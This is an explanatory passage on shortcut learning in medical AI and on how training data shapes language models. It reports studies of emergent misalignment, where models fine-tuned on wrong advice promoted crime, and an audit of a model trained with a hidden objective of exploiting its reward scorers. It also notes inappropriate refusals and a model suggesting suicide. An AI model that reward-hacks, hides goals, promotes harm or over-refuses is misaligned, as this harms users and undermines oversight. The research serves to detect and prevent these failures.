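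The signal was also hard to destroy. The team filtered images until only fine texture remained and its radiologists could no longer tell that the images were X-rays, yet networks trained on them still performed well. Networks did better than chance even with images of 4 × 4 pixels. In most cases, they performed almost as well with one ninth of a film as with the whole. Noise and blurring did more damage, lowering the AUROC to 0.74–0.80 and 0.64–0.72 respectively.

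Gichoya and colleagues doubted that the networks relied on how staff took the images, because the networks also worked at other hospitals and the results held when the team used images from only one hospital or one type of equipment. In two of the collections, all patients went through the same imaging process, "presumably independently of race".

Later work challenges that presumption. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a 2024 study by Lotter, which found that technical factors such as the imaging view contribute strongly to race recognition. Lotter also reported that mitigating these factors reduced underdiagnosis bias, so models less often labeled sick patients in some racial groups as healthy.

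A link of this kind can exist within one hospital and recur at others. Suppose 60% of one group's films are AP views, compared with 30% of another's, because more patients in the first group are too ill to stand. A rule that used only the view would have an AUROC of 0.65, the average of the 60% of the first group's films that are AP and the 70% of the second group's that are not. A radiologist would discover the link only by counting the views by race. The view is still unlikely to be the whole explanation, since 0.65 is far below 0.97.

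Experts have suggested causes for some other visible differences. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, a panel examined X-rays edited in ways that changed a network's prediction of Black race. More conspicuous bones raised the predicted probability, which might reflect bone density. Collarbones that sat higher relative to the top of the lungs lowered the probability, and the panel suspected that the groups differed in how often they had AP and PA views. Larger upper lungs also lowered it. They can be a sign of chronic lung disease, which Black patients may have less often or doctors may look for less often in Black patients.

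Machine settings seem to explain less. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) studied x-rays from one scanner model, with voltage and exposure held fixed. Networks given the full images still reached an AUROC of 0.99. The team did not list the view among the fixed factors, so this result doesn't contradict Lotter's.

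Burns and colleagues also discarded all the structure in each film and kept only the percentage of pixels at each shade of grey. From these percentages alone, the best model identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.77 when four sources were pooled. Within the separate sources, the best scores were between 0.60 and 0.73. Black patients made up different shares of each source, so some of the pooled model's score may have come from recognising the source, as in the two-hospital example.

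*RadDiff* (2026) goes further and attributes race prediction largely to non-biological confounders. The researchers trained a classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays, selected films that it confidently labelled White or Asian, and used software to describe the differences between the two sets in words. One large difference was how often the films were reported as normal. The comparison does not show that these differences caused the classifier's answers. The available evidence supports only the weaker claim that the way staff take X-rays supplies part of the signal, and nobody has accounted for the rest.

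### Recognising race and using it

A network that can learn to recognise race may not use race when it diagnoses disease. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability", but acknowledge that they did not measure any new disparity. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that the models best at predicting demographics had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups. This is a correlation across models, so a third factor could explain both the demographic predictions and the accuracy gaps.

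Sutariya and Petersen summarise contrary evidence. Glocker and colleagues found that models trained to diagnose a single disease held about as much information about race as a network trained on ordinary photographs, so any racial shortcut was probably minor. Differences in underdiagnosis between groups also tended to disappear after researchers accounted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

Their experiment shows that the two can be only loosely connected. They trained networks to diagnose 11 conditions, then froze each network and trained a small classifier to predict race from the network's internal representation. They also tried blacking out everything except the lungs and their surroundings, or cropping the film to a rectangle around the lungs. The table shows the results on films from another hospital system.

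| Films | AUROC for race | AUROC for diagnosis | Average gap in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Blacked out outside the lungs | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |

Blacking out the surroundings removed the most information about race but did not narrow the gap. Cropping narrowed the gap slightly here, but on films from the original hospital the gap was slightly larger with cropping than without. An engineer worried about unequal diagnoses should therefore measure that inequality directly.

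### Beer and refried beans

Race has plausible connections to a patient's body and medical care, but Hill and colleagues chose labels that would be absurd to look for in an X-ray. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, they trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients abstained from beer or from refried beans. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US study of knee disease. The hospital calls the networks' accuracy surprising. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate and adds that the networks came with equally spurious saliency maps.

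The researchers attribute the predictions to confounders such as X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. Where a person lives can affect both what they eat and which machine takes their X-ray. Suppose two clinics each examine 1,000 people, and 60% of those at the first eat refried beans but only 20% at the second. A network that recognised only the clinic would correctly classify 600 of the 800 bean eaters (75%) and 800 of the 1,200 others (67%), for an AUROC of about 0.71.

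Some of the signal could also come from the knee itself. Men have larger knees on average and may drink more beer, so a network could predict beer drinking fairly well from bone size. That correlation might hold at every hospital in the country without beer having any visible effect on the knee.

Trying to remove the confounders helped only marginally, because the networks learned other patterns instead. Hill told Dartmouth Health that a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. He concluded that "the burden of proof just goes way up" when researchers use such models to discover new patterns in medicine.

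The bean result is easy to reject because it is obviously absurd. If the same network had predicted heart disease from knee X-rays with the same accuracy, the researchers might have announced a discovery, and a cardiologist could probably have suggested an explanation.

### Knee pain that the standard grades miss

The Osteoarthritis Initiative also provides an example of the opposite error. Black patients with osteoarthritis report much more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. Radiologists usually measure the damage with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations, so it may miss some causes of pain. Doctors could then attribute the extra pain to something outside the knee, such as stress, even if the cause is in the knee.

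In 2021, a team of computer scientists and economists tested this by training a network to predict the pain that patients reported in each knee, rather than the grades that radiologists assigned. They developed the network on 25,049 X-rays of 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 X-rays of another 1,295 people.

In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients, 97% of whom were white. Among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of the disparity. Adjusting for the network's score reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the score accounted for 43%. The score also accounted for twice as much of the income disparity as the grade did, and 3.6 times as much of the education disparity.

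This network would have looked less accurate than one that copied radiologists' grades if it had been judged by its agreement with radiologists. Its predictions accounted for 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grades, so they were still far from precise.

A network that only recognised Black patients and predicted more pain for them could account for the entire racial disparity in pain without detecting any problem in their knees. The team therefore tested the network's score among patients of the same race and found that it predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did. The score also still predicted pain after they adjusted for race and socioeconomic status together. These checks show that the network learned more than race, though it could have learned race as well.

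More convincing evidence comes from a further experiment, in which the team retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn to associate being Black with pain. It still accounted for about a fifth of the racial disparity, 2.3 times as much as the grades did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse datasets accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grades. The team's explanation is that diverse data helps a network learn causes of pain that are more common in underserved patients. Some of the difference could instead come from recognising race, and the experiment can't separate the two.

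The team also found no sign that the network relied on image artefacts or on features specific to one recruitment site. A test on knees from an entirely different study would be stronger evidence, given the results Hill and colleagues later obtained from the same collection. The team also calls for validation in independent populations.

Doctors are more likely to offer knee replacement to patients with higher grades. If they used the network's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. The study could not show whether those patients would benefit from surgery.

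### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

The knee-pain team could not say what the network had found in the X-rays, but Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes a case in which researchers identified the feature. A biomarker is a measurable sign of a disease, such as the level of a protein in the blood. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, examined Pleiades, which the company Prima Mente built to model DNA and its chemical modifications.

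Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente trained a classifier to recognise Alzheimer's disease from Pleiades' representations of these fragments, using data from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, the attachment of small chemical groups to DNA, so the researchers expected the classifier to rely on methylation.

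They first trained simple probes on the representations and found information about both methylation and fragment length. To find out which the classifier relied on, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a representation into many separate features, and calculated how strongly each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

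The researchers then built a much simpler model without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 candidate features, and kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training data. They converted each person's measurements to ranks, so a shift that affected all regions equally would have no effect.

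On 25 people from a separate study called OPTIMA, this model had an AUROC of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.95), while a model based on methylation had an AUROC of 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79). The intervals overlap so much that the advantage of fragment length is uncertain. If 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's, the AUROC would be based on only 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person, and moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower it by about 0.08.

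Goodfire says that fragment length may track the disease or a confounder, and that larger tests are under way. The trade publication GEN reported more confidently that Pleiades had "demonstrated" that the fragmentation patterns can serve as biomarkers. The interpretability work shows which feature the classifier used, but not whether that feature is related to Alzheimer's, and the data from the 25 people provide only preliminary evidence on that.

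### Telling a shortcut from a discovery

Fragment length is a good example for working through the remaining steps because researchers can name and measure it but don't yet know why it predicts the disease.

**Each explanation should come with a proposed mechanism.** DNA in a cell is wound around spools of protein, with about 167 base pairs per spool. If Alzheimer's changes how cells package their DNA or how they die, the fragments could become shorter. A laboratory technician might instead suggest that the healthy volunteers' blood samples stood longer before processing than the patients' did. When a sample stands too long, white blood cells burst and add long pieces of DNA, so the patients' fragments would look short by comparison.

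The explanations lead to different predictions. The effect of a delay should grow the longer the sample stands, whereas the effect of a disease process should be strongest in DNA from affected cells. Some findings that seem to support a disease process are consistent with either explanation. The model failed to recognise Parkinson's disease (AUROC 0.51), which Goodfire takes as a hint that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. But a fault in collecting the Alzheimer's samples would also be absent from the Parkinson's data. Several of the chosen regions lie near genes linked to Alzheimer's, but the researchers had selected all 354 regions for their relevance to cell types involved in the disease.

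A plausible mechanism still needs to be tested, because experts can think of one for almost any correlation. Bone density was a reasonable explanation for how the networks recognized race, but they did nearly as well with the bones obscured.

Researchers could vary how data are acquired while keeping the patient the same. For example, they could take several tubes of blood from one person at one visit, process one immediately and another after six hours, and send a third to a different laboratory. Suppose short fragments make up 20% of the DNA in patients and 17% in healthy people. If a six-hour delay lowers the same person's figure from 20% to 16%, handling alone could produce the whole difference between the groups. If the figure only falls to 19.8%, a delay of that length does not explain the difference.

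The experiment can rule out only the factors the researchers thought to vary. It is also harder to do with X-rays, because each extra film exposes the patient to radiation. Researchers could instead find patients who already had an AP and a PA film within a day or two, and check whether a model's prediction changes with the view.

A good test site is one without the suspected confounder, such as a clinic where the same nurses draw everyone's blood and the same laboratory processes it in mixed batches. A new hospital is not enough if different people also handle patients' and volunteers' samples there. A site where patients' samples wait longer than volunteers' would be even more informative, since a shortcut based on the delay should then predict the wrong group.

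The people in OPTIMA differed from the training group in age, in how doctors had diagnosed them, and possibly in how their samples were collected and sequenced. These differences make OPTIMA a useful test, but Goodfire doesn't report whether samples from OPTIMA's patients and volunteers were handled the same way.

Researchers could run a prospective study, in which they fix the model and its threshold, then take blood from everyone referred to several memory clinics before anyone knows the diagnosis. Specialists would later diagnose each person without seeing the model's score. Staff could not handle the patients' samples differently, because they would not know which people had Alzheimer's. The study would also include people with other causes of memory loss, whom a doctor needs to distinguish from those with Alzheimer's. GEN reports that Prima Mente is conducting longitudinal studies, which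 follow people over time, but the published evidence does not yet include a test of this kind.

If fragment length passed all these tests, it could be useful to doctors even if biologists still disagreed about the mechanism. If it failed the second test, researchers could try to standardise the handling and see whether any signal remained.

### When nobody can name the feature

Researchers cannot follow the whole procedure for the race signal or the knee-pain score, because they don't know which feature needs a mechanism. Commonly measured radiological features, including the standard grade, accounted for 73% of the variation in the knee-pain network's score. The rest could be an unrecognised sign of disease, a trace of the equipment, a clue to who the patient is, or noise.

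Knowing which part of an image the network uses would only slightly narrow down which feature it relies on, as the glaucoma experiment by Sourget and colleagues showed. Even if the network used only the bones of the knee, their size could be a proxy for the patient's sex.

Some tests work even when nobody has identified the feature the network relies on. Researchers can X-ray the same knees on two machines and see whether the score changes, or try the network at hospitals that differ in as many ways as possible. Each test the network passes rules out another group of explanations. But researchers can't deliberately choose a hospital where the confounder is absent without some idea of what it is, and a network that relies on a shortcut present at every hospital tested will pass every time. More data of the same kind can't settle whether the network relies on a confounder either, as the coloured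 digits showed.

A randomised trial could test whether surgeons should use the network's score. They would use the score to decide whether to offer knee replacement to half of the patients and the usual grade to decide for the other half, then compare the two groups' pain a year later. If the first group had less pain, using the score would be justified in those hospitals, whatever the network had detected. The surgeons would still not know which changes could make the score unreliable, so they would have to test it again whenever a hospital replaced its X-ray machines or began to treat a different population.

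## Text datasets for language models

An engineer can read text more easily than X-rays, but reading individual examples may not reveal a correlation, because it is a pattern across many examples and each one can look normal on its own. A text may also contain an error that only a specialist would recognise. A language model, which learns to predict and write text, can also learn information that the words don't state, such as when somebody wrote them.

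### Clues in the answer options

Examiners have long known that the wording of a multiple-choice question can give away the answer. For example, a question about a swollen knee might offer "gout", "a sprain", "bursitis" and "septic arthritis after a recent joint injection". A doctor checking the question would confirm that the fourth option is correct, but a student who knows no medicine might also choose it because it is the longest and most specific.

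In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such clues in six datasets with a total of 7,706 medical questions about images. They gave models either the whole question or only parts of it. They selected and repaired 1,000 questions to make a harder test, also called MedQA-MM.

| What the models saw | Accuracy, six datasets | Accuracy, MedQA-MM |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% | 26.6% |
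| Image and options | 43.8% | 28.5% |
| Question and options | 54.0% | 5.2% |
| Options only | 29.7% | 12.3% |

On the original datasets, the models' scores fell by less than nine points when the image was removed. Some of the remaining performance is legitimate, since a patient's history can point to a diagnosis, but a good score on these questions is weak evidence that a model can read the image. On one dataset, a program trained to guess using only the answer options, their measurable properties and the dataset's name was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

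To find out which clues mattered, the team had GPT-5.4 rewrite some of the options without changing the correct answer. Seventeen model configurations then answered the original and edited questions 20 times each. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points on 306 questions where the correct option had been the longest or most specific. It fell by 4.8 points on 101 questions where only the correct option had mentioned a detail such as a location or direction, and by 3.5 points on 101 where words such as "always" had made wrong options implausible.

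In the length experiment, models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. The rewriting therefore drew models to the rewritten options and did not just make the questions harder. But the longer wrong options may also be more convincing, so length may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

Medical reviewers checked samples of the edits and judged 142 of 150 rewritten option sets medically valid, along with 45 of 46 images from which GPT-5.4 had removed arrows or similar marks. If the error rate for option sets held across all 508 rewritten questions, about 27 would be medically faulty.

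The division of labour is the reverse of the one for chest drains. An engineer can find the longest option with a few lines of code, while a clinician checking the medicine may never notice its length. But a clinician must judge whether the rewritten question still has exactly one right answer.

The new test also has weaknesses. Accuracy without the image was 5.2%, far below what guessing would give, probably because the team favoured questions that models could not answer without it. Low scores may therefore reflect this selection as much as the removal of clues. The team classified 70 of the models' errors on the new test, and the largest group, 29, came from problems with the questions or data. Models also did most of the screening, and people reviewed only samples.

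### Wrong medical advice

A clinician is more useful when the medical content itself is wrong. This matters for fine-tuning, in which engineers train an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when such a dataset contains bad advice.

The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, like advice never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail, and an engineer without medical training could easily accept the ones about health.

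The team fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on these datasets and asked each copy 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects led models to promote harmful, illegal or unethical acts, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread of bad behaviour beyond the subject of training.

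Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong ones. The difference may partly come from the scoring, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the team counted as incoherent. In health, a dataset of 6,000 answers caused misbehaviour when 25% of them were subtly wrong.

A clinician who removed the incorrect answers would prevent the problem without having to foresee that bad health advice could make a model recommend crime. But the experiment doesn't measure how many of the subtle errors a clinician would find, and finding 1,500 errors among 6,000 answers would take a lot of careful reading.

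Later experiments had different results on how easily the behaviour spreads. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on any of three sets of bad advice, one of them medical. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), two small models showed negligible misalignment after training on data that was half bad medical advice and half ordinary conversation. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on medical data and found consistent effects in those with more than 200 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) but not in those with fewer than 70 billion.

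Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, nevertheless found that five models of 14 billion parameters or fewer gave unsafe advice on other subjects after training on unsafe medical advice. This is a lower bar than wanting to rule the world, which may explain some of the disagreement. They also found that the spread follows a rule:

Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_medical),

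where p_medical and p_other are the shares of unsafe answers in medicine and in another subject, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. The constants α and β depend on the pair of subjects. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.8, a model that gave unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe advice on the other subject about 31% of the time. At 90% in medicine, the other figure would be about 70%.

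For medical and do-it-yourself advice, the rule explained 97% of the variation across models and training settings. It was less accurate at predicting results for a model left out of the calculation, where it explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice. Engineers can therefore estimate how far a fault will spread, but only after they have identified and measured it.

### Outdated bird names

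A dataset can also change a model's behaviour when every answer in it is harmless. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues described fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 208 examples. Each example asked for a bird species and gave a 19th-century name that is no longer used, such as "Arctic Yager" or "Black-capped Titmouse". The names came from Audubon's *Birds of America*. Training went through the list three times.

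The model then answered questions that had nothing to do with birds as if it were living in the 19th century. It named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention, and said that the United States had 38 states. (The country had 38 states from 1876 to 1889, but only 26 when Audubon finished his book in 1838, so the model had not simply moved to the date of its source.)

The researchers offer a tentative explanation based on Bayes' rule:

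P(persona | answers) ∝ P(answers | persona) × P(persona).

A persona here is a consistent way of behaving. A modern assistant is very unlikely to give only outdated names. Even if it gave an outdated name one time in ten, the chance of 208 in a row would be 10⁻²⁰⁸. Two other personas fit the answers equally well, one that belongs to the 19th century in general and one that does so only when asked about birds. The outcome therefore depends on P(persona), the probability of each persona under the model before fine-tuning. The model's earlier training data contained many 19th-century writers, but presumably nobody who was modern on every subject except birds.

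A control with modern bird names can show whether the age of the names matters or any bird names would have the same effect. The researchers prepared two such lists, one of 171 names from Audubon's book that people still use and one of 208 modern names written by a language model. The first is the stricter comparison because its names come from the same book as the old names.

The effect is much harder to find in smaller models. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) note that Betley and colleagues saw a much weaker effect in one open model and no significant effect in another, Qwen3-8B. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and a smaller Gemma model on 5,000 requests to name a bird, each beginning with a user's name. Whether the training answers were all outdated names or all names still in use, at most 4.9% of the models' later answers sounded as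 if they came from the 19th century. Because the effect was so small, the comparison can't show why GPT-4.1 changed.

Even the 4.9% may be too high, because a language model scored the answers. When a person checked 220 answers that the model had marked as 19th-century, only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century persona.

### Could an ornithologist have predicted it?

An ornithologist would have recognised the names as outdated and could have replaced them. People without that knowledge can choose the wrong replacements. Clarke and colleagues used a list that paired old names with modern ones, and five of the pairs named the wrong species.

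An ornithologist who recognised the old names would not necessarily have predicted their effect on a language model. The ornithologist might well have said that the answers sounded like those of "a Victorian naturalist", but nothing in ornithology suggests that a computer program would therefore miscount the states. An ornithologist might even have approved the list for a project on the history of bird names, for which every entry would be correct.

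The same problem arises with datasets that have no faults for an expert to correct. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish. A chef could have confirmed that every dish was Israeli, but the model also began to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

Specialists in language models can't reliably predict these effects either. Betley and colleagues say they have no general theory of which datasets will cause such effects. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts more systematically in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time, such as cooperation or narcissism, and measured how this affected the other traits in a set of 24. One unwelcome side effect was that training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to help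 with harmful requests.

Claude Opus 5.5 then tried to predict the side effects without seeing the results. Its best forecasts had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the measurements. The side effects of the same training on other models were much better predictors, with a correlation of 0.71. No human experts took part, so an experienced researcher might do better than Claude.

Engineers should therefore fine-tune a trial model and ask it about subjects unrelated to the dataset. They would probably choose a small model to save money, but a small model would have falsely reassured them about the bird names.

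### Traits hidden in numbers

A reader of the bird-name data can see that the answers are old. But Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can also pass from one model to another through text that shows no visible sign of it, an effect they call subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but properly formatted numbers, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, without telling it anything about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it may answer "cat" far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

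No subject knowledge helps here. A zoologist has nothing to read, and a mathematician would find a list of unremarkable numbers.

Cloud and colleagues found that a student model picks up a teacher's preference only if both start from the same base model. One hypothesis, from Zur and colleagues, is that making one word more likely in a model also changes the probability of unrelated words. If a teacher's preference for cats makes it produce certain digits more often, training a student on those digits will also make it more likely to express a preference for cats. A student built on a different base would have different links between words, so training on the same digits would not have the same effect.

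The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but fragile in the open models that Nief and colleagues studied. They mostly fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The trait transferred best when this addition was medium-sized, and not at all when they trained the whole model.

The effect also depended on the opening instructions. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, one Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training. With no instructions, it did so in 12.9%, not far above its starting rate of 8.9%.

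Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. This is well supported for the open models they tested, but they could not check the models with the strongest effect, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Either way, an engineer who fine-tunes an open model with LoRA is using the method that allows the effect.

The useful information about a dataset written by a model is its origin. If engineers know that a model wrote the data, which base model it was built on and what instructions it had, they can see that there is a risk. They could also use a teacher with a different base. An interviewer would ask a park ranger the same kind of question about how patrol records were made, but for model-written data the answer is in somebody's files.

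### What access to the model adds

When reading the data isn't enough, engineers can examine the model trained on it. In an audit published in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find it.

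The result suggests that talking to a model is a poor way to discover what it has learned. But the successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, so the comparison can't show which helped more, and only one team had neither.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI show more directly how to learn about a dataset from a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool Goodfire used on the Alzheimer's classifier, to break GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They then measured each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning on wrong advice, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.

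The team strengthened and weakened these features to find out which ones affected the model's behaviour. Strengthening some made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening them made the fine-tuned models behave better. The feature with the strongest effect responded mainly to speech by morally dubious characters in the model's earlier training text, so the team named it "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm. The likely explanation, similar to the one for the bird names, is that a model that has to give bad advice can do so by imitating the sort of character who gives it.

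The toxic-persona feature also gave an early warning. When only 5% of the health answers were wrong, the models still scored 0% for misbehaviour on the 44 questions, but the feature was already clearly more active. A clinician could then check the answers. If 300 answers in a dataset of 6,000 were wrong, a clinician who read 50 at random and recognised every error would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one.

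The team acknowledges that finding the feature was easier than a real audit would be. They already knew how the models misbehaved and had questions that brought the behaviour out. In a further test, they set those questions aside and looked only at how the features responded to the fine-tuning data. The toxic-persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had increased most. An auditor would then have to work out what each of the 100 means and which of them matter. The team didn't test whether people could do that without already knowing the answer.

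A rise in such a feature shows that something in the dataset is wrong, but not which examples are responsible. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tried to rank the examples. In the simpler of their two methods, they calculate the direction in which each training example pushes the model's internal numbers, and compare it with the direction that would produce more harmful answers:

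score = cos(g_example, g_harm).

The score is near 1 if the two directions agree and near 0 if they are unrelated. This method measures how examples change the model rather than which features they activate.

The team tested the rankings by removing examples and retraining. A model fine-tuned on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the 20% the team's methods ranked most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the 20% ranked least influential raised it to almost 55%.

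A reader would have had trouble choosing the same examples. WildGuard, a program that scores how harmful a text is, separated good advice from bad almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9998), but removing the advice it scored as most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate. The most influential examples also differed between models, so no single list of them would suit every model.

The practical gain was small, however. Even the least influential examples made a model misaligned when the team trained it on them alone. The calculation also requires samples of the harmful answers, so somebody has to discover the misbehaviour first. If a clinician can identify the wrong advice, removing all of it is better than removing the most influential fifth.

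### Planted faults and natural ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from faults that researchers planted, which may be unusually easy to find. OpenAI's team deliberately asked for incorrect medical answers, Betley and colleagues compiled the list of old names, and Marks and colleagues trained the hidden objective into a model.

Training on a short, uniform dataset leaves a strong trace in a model. Researchers who compared models' internal activity before and after such training could identify the dataset's subject from the change, even when the models were processing unrelated text. Hunter and colleagues cite a warning by Minder and colleagues that such narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for other models. A commercial model learns from many datasets, and a fault in one could leave a much fainter trace.

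The clues in the medical exam questions are natural, since examiners wrote them unintentionally. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) looks for natural faults in released language models, using an automatic search for behaviour that appears in the wrong context. For each behaviour, the search produced 75 outputs per model. Claude Opus 4.5 used code inappropriately in 32% of outputs and refused inappropriately in 1%. For Tülu 3, the figures were 47% and 97%. The search targeted failures, so these figures don't show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

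Hunter and colleagues cite research that traces surprising behaviour of this kind to incidental patterns in the training data, such as a link between how a text is formatted and what it is about. Such patterns can arise even when every example is accurate. If most of the carefully formatted questions in a dataset are about programming, a model may treat careful formatting as a request for code. An expert could approve every one of those questions without noticing the link, which an engineer would find only by comparing formats across subjects.

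Broad misbehaviour seems to be rarer after fine-tuning on ordinary text written by people. When OpenAI fine-tuned models on such text, they became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. One internal model, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests, already suggested suicide to some users without prompting. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data made it do so more often, so the fault lay in the model's earlier training, and a review of the new dataset would not have found it.

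## Removing a shortcut and deciding whether the result is fit for use

Once somebody has named a shortcut, engineers can deal with it in several ways, and they often combine two or more.

| Option | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Collect new data | Time and money, especially if cases are rare | The new data contain the same correlation |
| Balance the existing data | Discarded or repeated cases | A combination of feature and label never occurs |
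| Remove or mask the feature | Work to locate it, and some lost information | The feature covers the whole input, or the mask becomes a clue |
| Label the feature and penalise reliance on it | Labels for the feature, and often longer training | The labels are wrong, or the model has another shortcut |
| Restrict the model's use | Patients whom the model can't help | Staff ignore the restriction, or only easy cases remain |

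In the two-hospital example, 400 of A's 1,000 patients had the disease, but only 20 of B's 1,000 did. To find another 380 diseased patients at B, where 2% have the disease, staff would have to X-ray about 19,000 more people. Balancing the existing films is cheaper. The engineers could keep only 12 of A's diseased patients, which would lower A's rate to 2% but leave only 32 in the whole dataset. They could instead show the network each of B's 20 diseased patients about 33 times as often, which would raise B's rate to 40%, but the network might memorise those films. If B had no diseased patients, like the NIH source in the COVID-19 datasets, neither method would work.

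Masking works best on an object that a program can find reliably, but it can create a new shortcut. If engineers black out every chest drain, and most drains appear on films with a pneumothorax, a black patch will predict pneumothorax as well as the drain did. To prevent this, they would have to put similar patches on films without drains.

Some shortcuts can't be masked because they aren't confined to one part of the input. Programs that grade spoken English, for example, may give higher scores to longer answers. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) points out that many existing remedies require the shortcut to be an explicit input that engineers can remove or reweight. A network that receives the whole recording can infer its length even if length isn't a separate input.

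Restricting a model's use avoids retraining, but the model has to remain useful within the restriction. For example, limiting a pneumothorax detector that relies on chest drains to patients who have them would exclude those who most need a diagnosis.

### One penalty, step by step

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares several ways of separating information about a disease from information about a confounder. In one task, networks had to detect fluid around the lungs on CheXpert X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confounder. The team chose the training X-rays so that sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of them.

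One of the methods penalises distance correlation, a measure of how strongly two sets of numbers depend on each other:

1. The network turns each film into four numbers and divides them into two pairs, z₁ and z₂.
2. One simple classifier predicts the diagnosis from z₁, and another predicts the patient's sex from z₂. Every training film therefore needs a label for sex as well as for the disease.
3. For each batch of films, the program measures how far apart every two films are in z₁ and how far apart they are in z₂. If the same films tend to be far apart in both, the two pairs contain overlapping information. The distance correlation D summarises this overlap, from 0 (none) to 1.
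4. Training minimises L + λD(z₁, z₂), where L is the average error of the two classifiers and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a batch has four films, and z₁ separates films 1 and 2 from films 3 and 4. If z₂ separates them the same way, D is 1. If z₂ separates films 1 and 3 from films 2 and 4, D is 0, because knowing a film's group under z₁ doesn't help predict its group under z₂.

This penalty has a drawback when the disease and the confounder are linked in the training data. An ideal network would have a z₁ that records only the diagnosis and a z₂ that records only the sex, each as a 0 or a 1. Since the two agree in 95% of the films, D would be 0.9, and training would penalise the network for doing what the engineers wanted. If they first balance the films so that all four combinations of diagnosis and sex are equally common, D falls to 0 for the same network.

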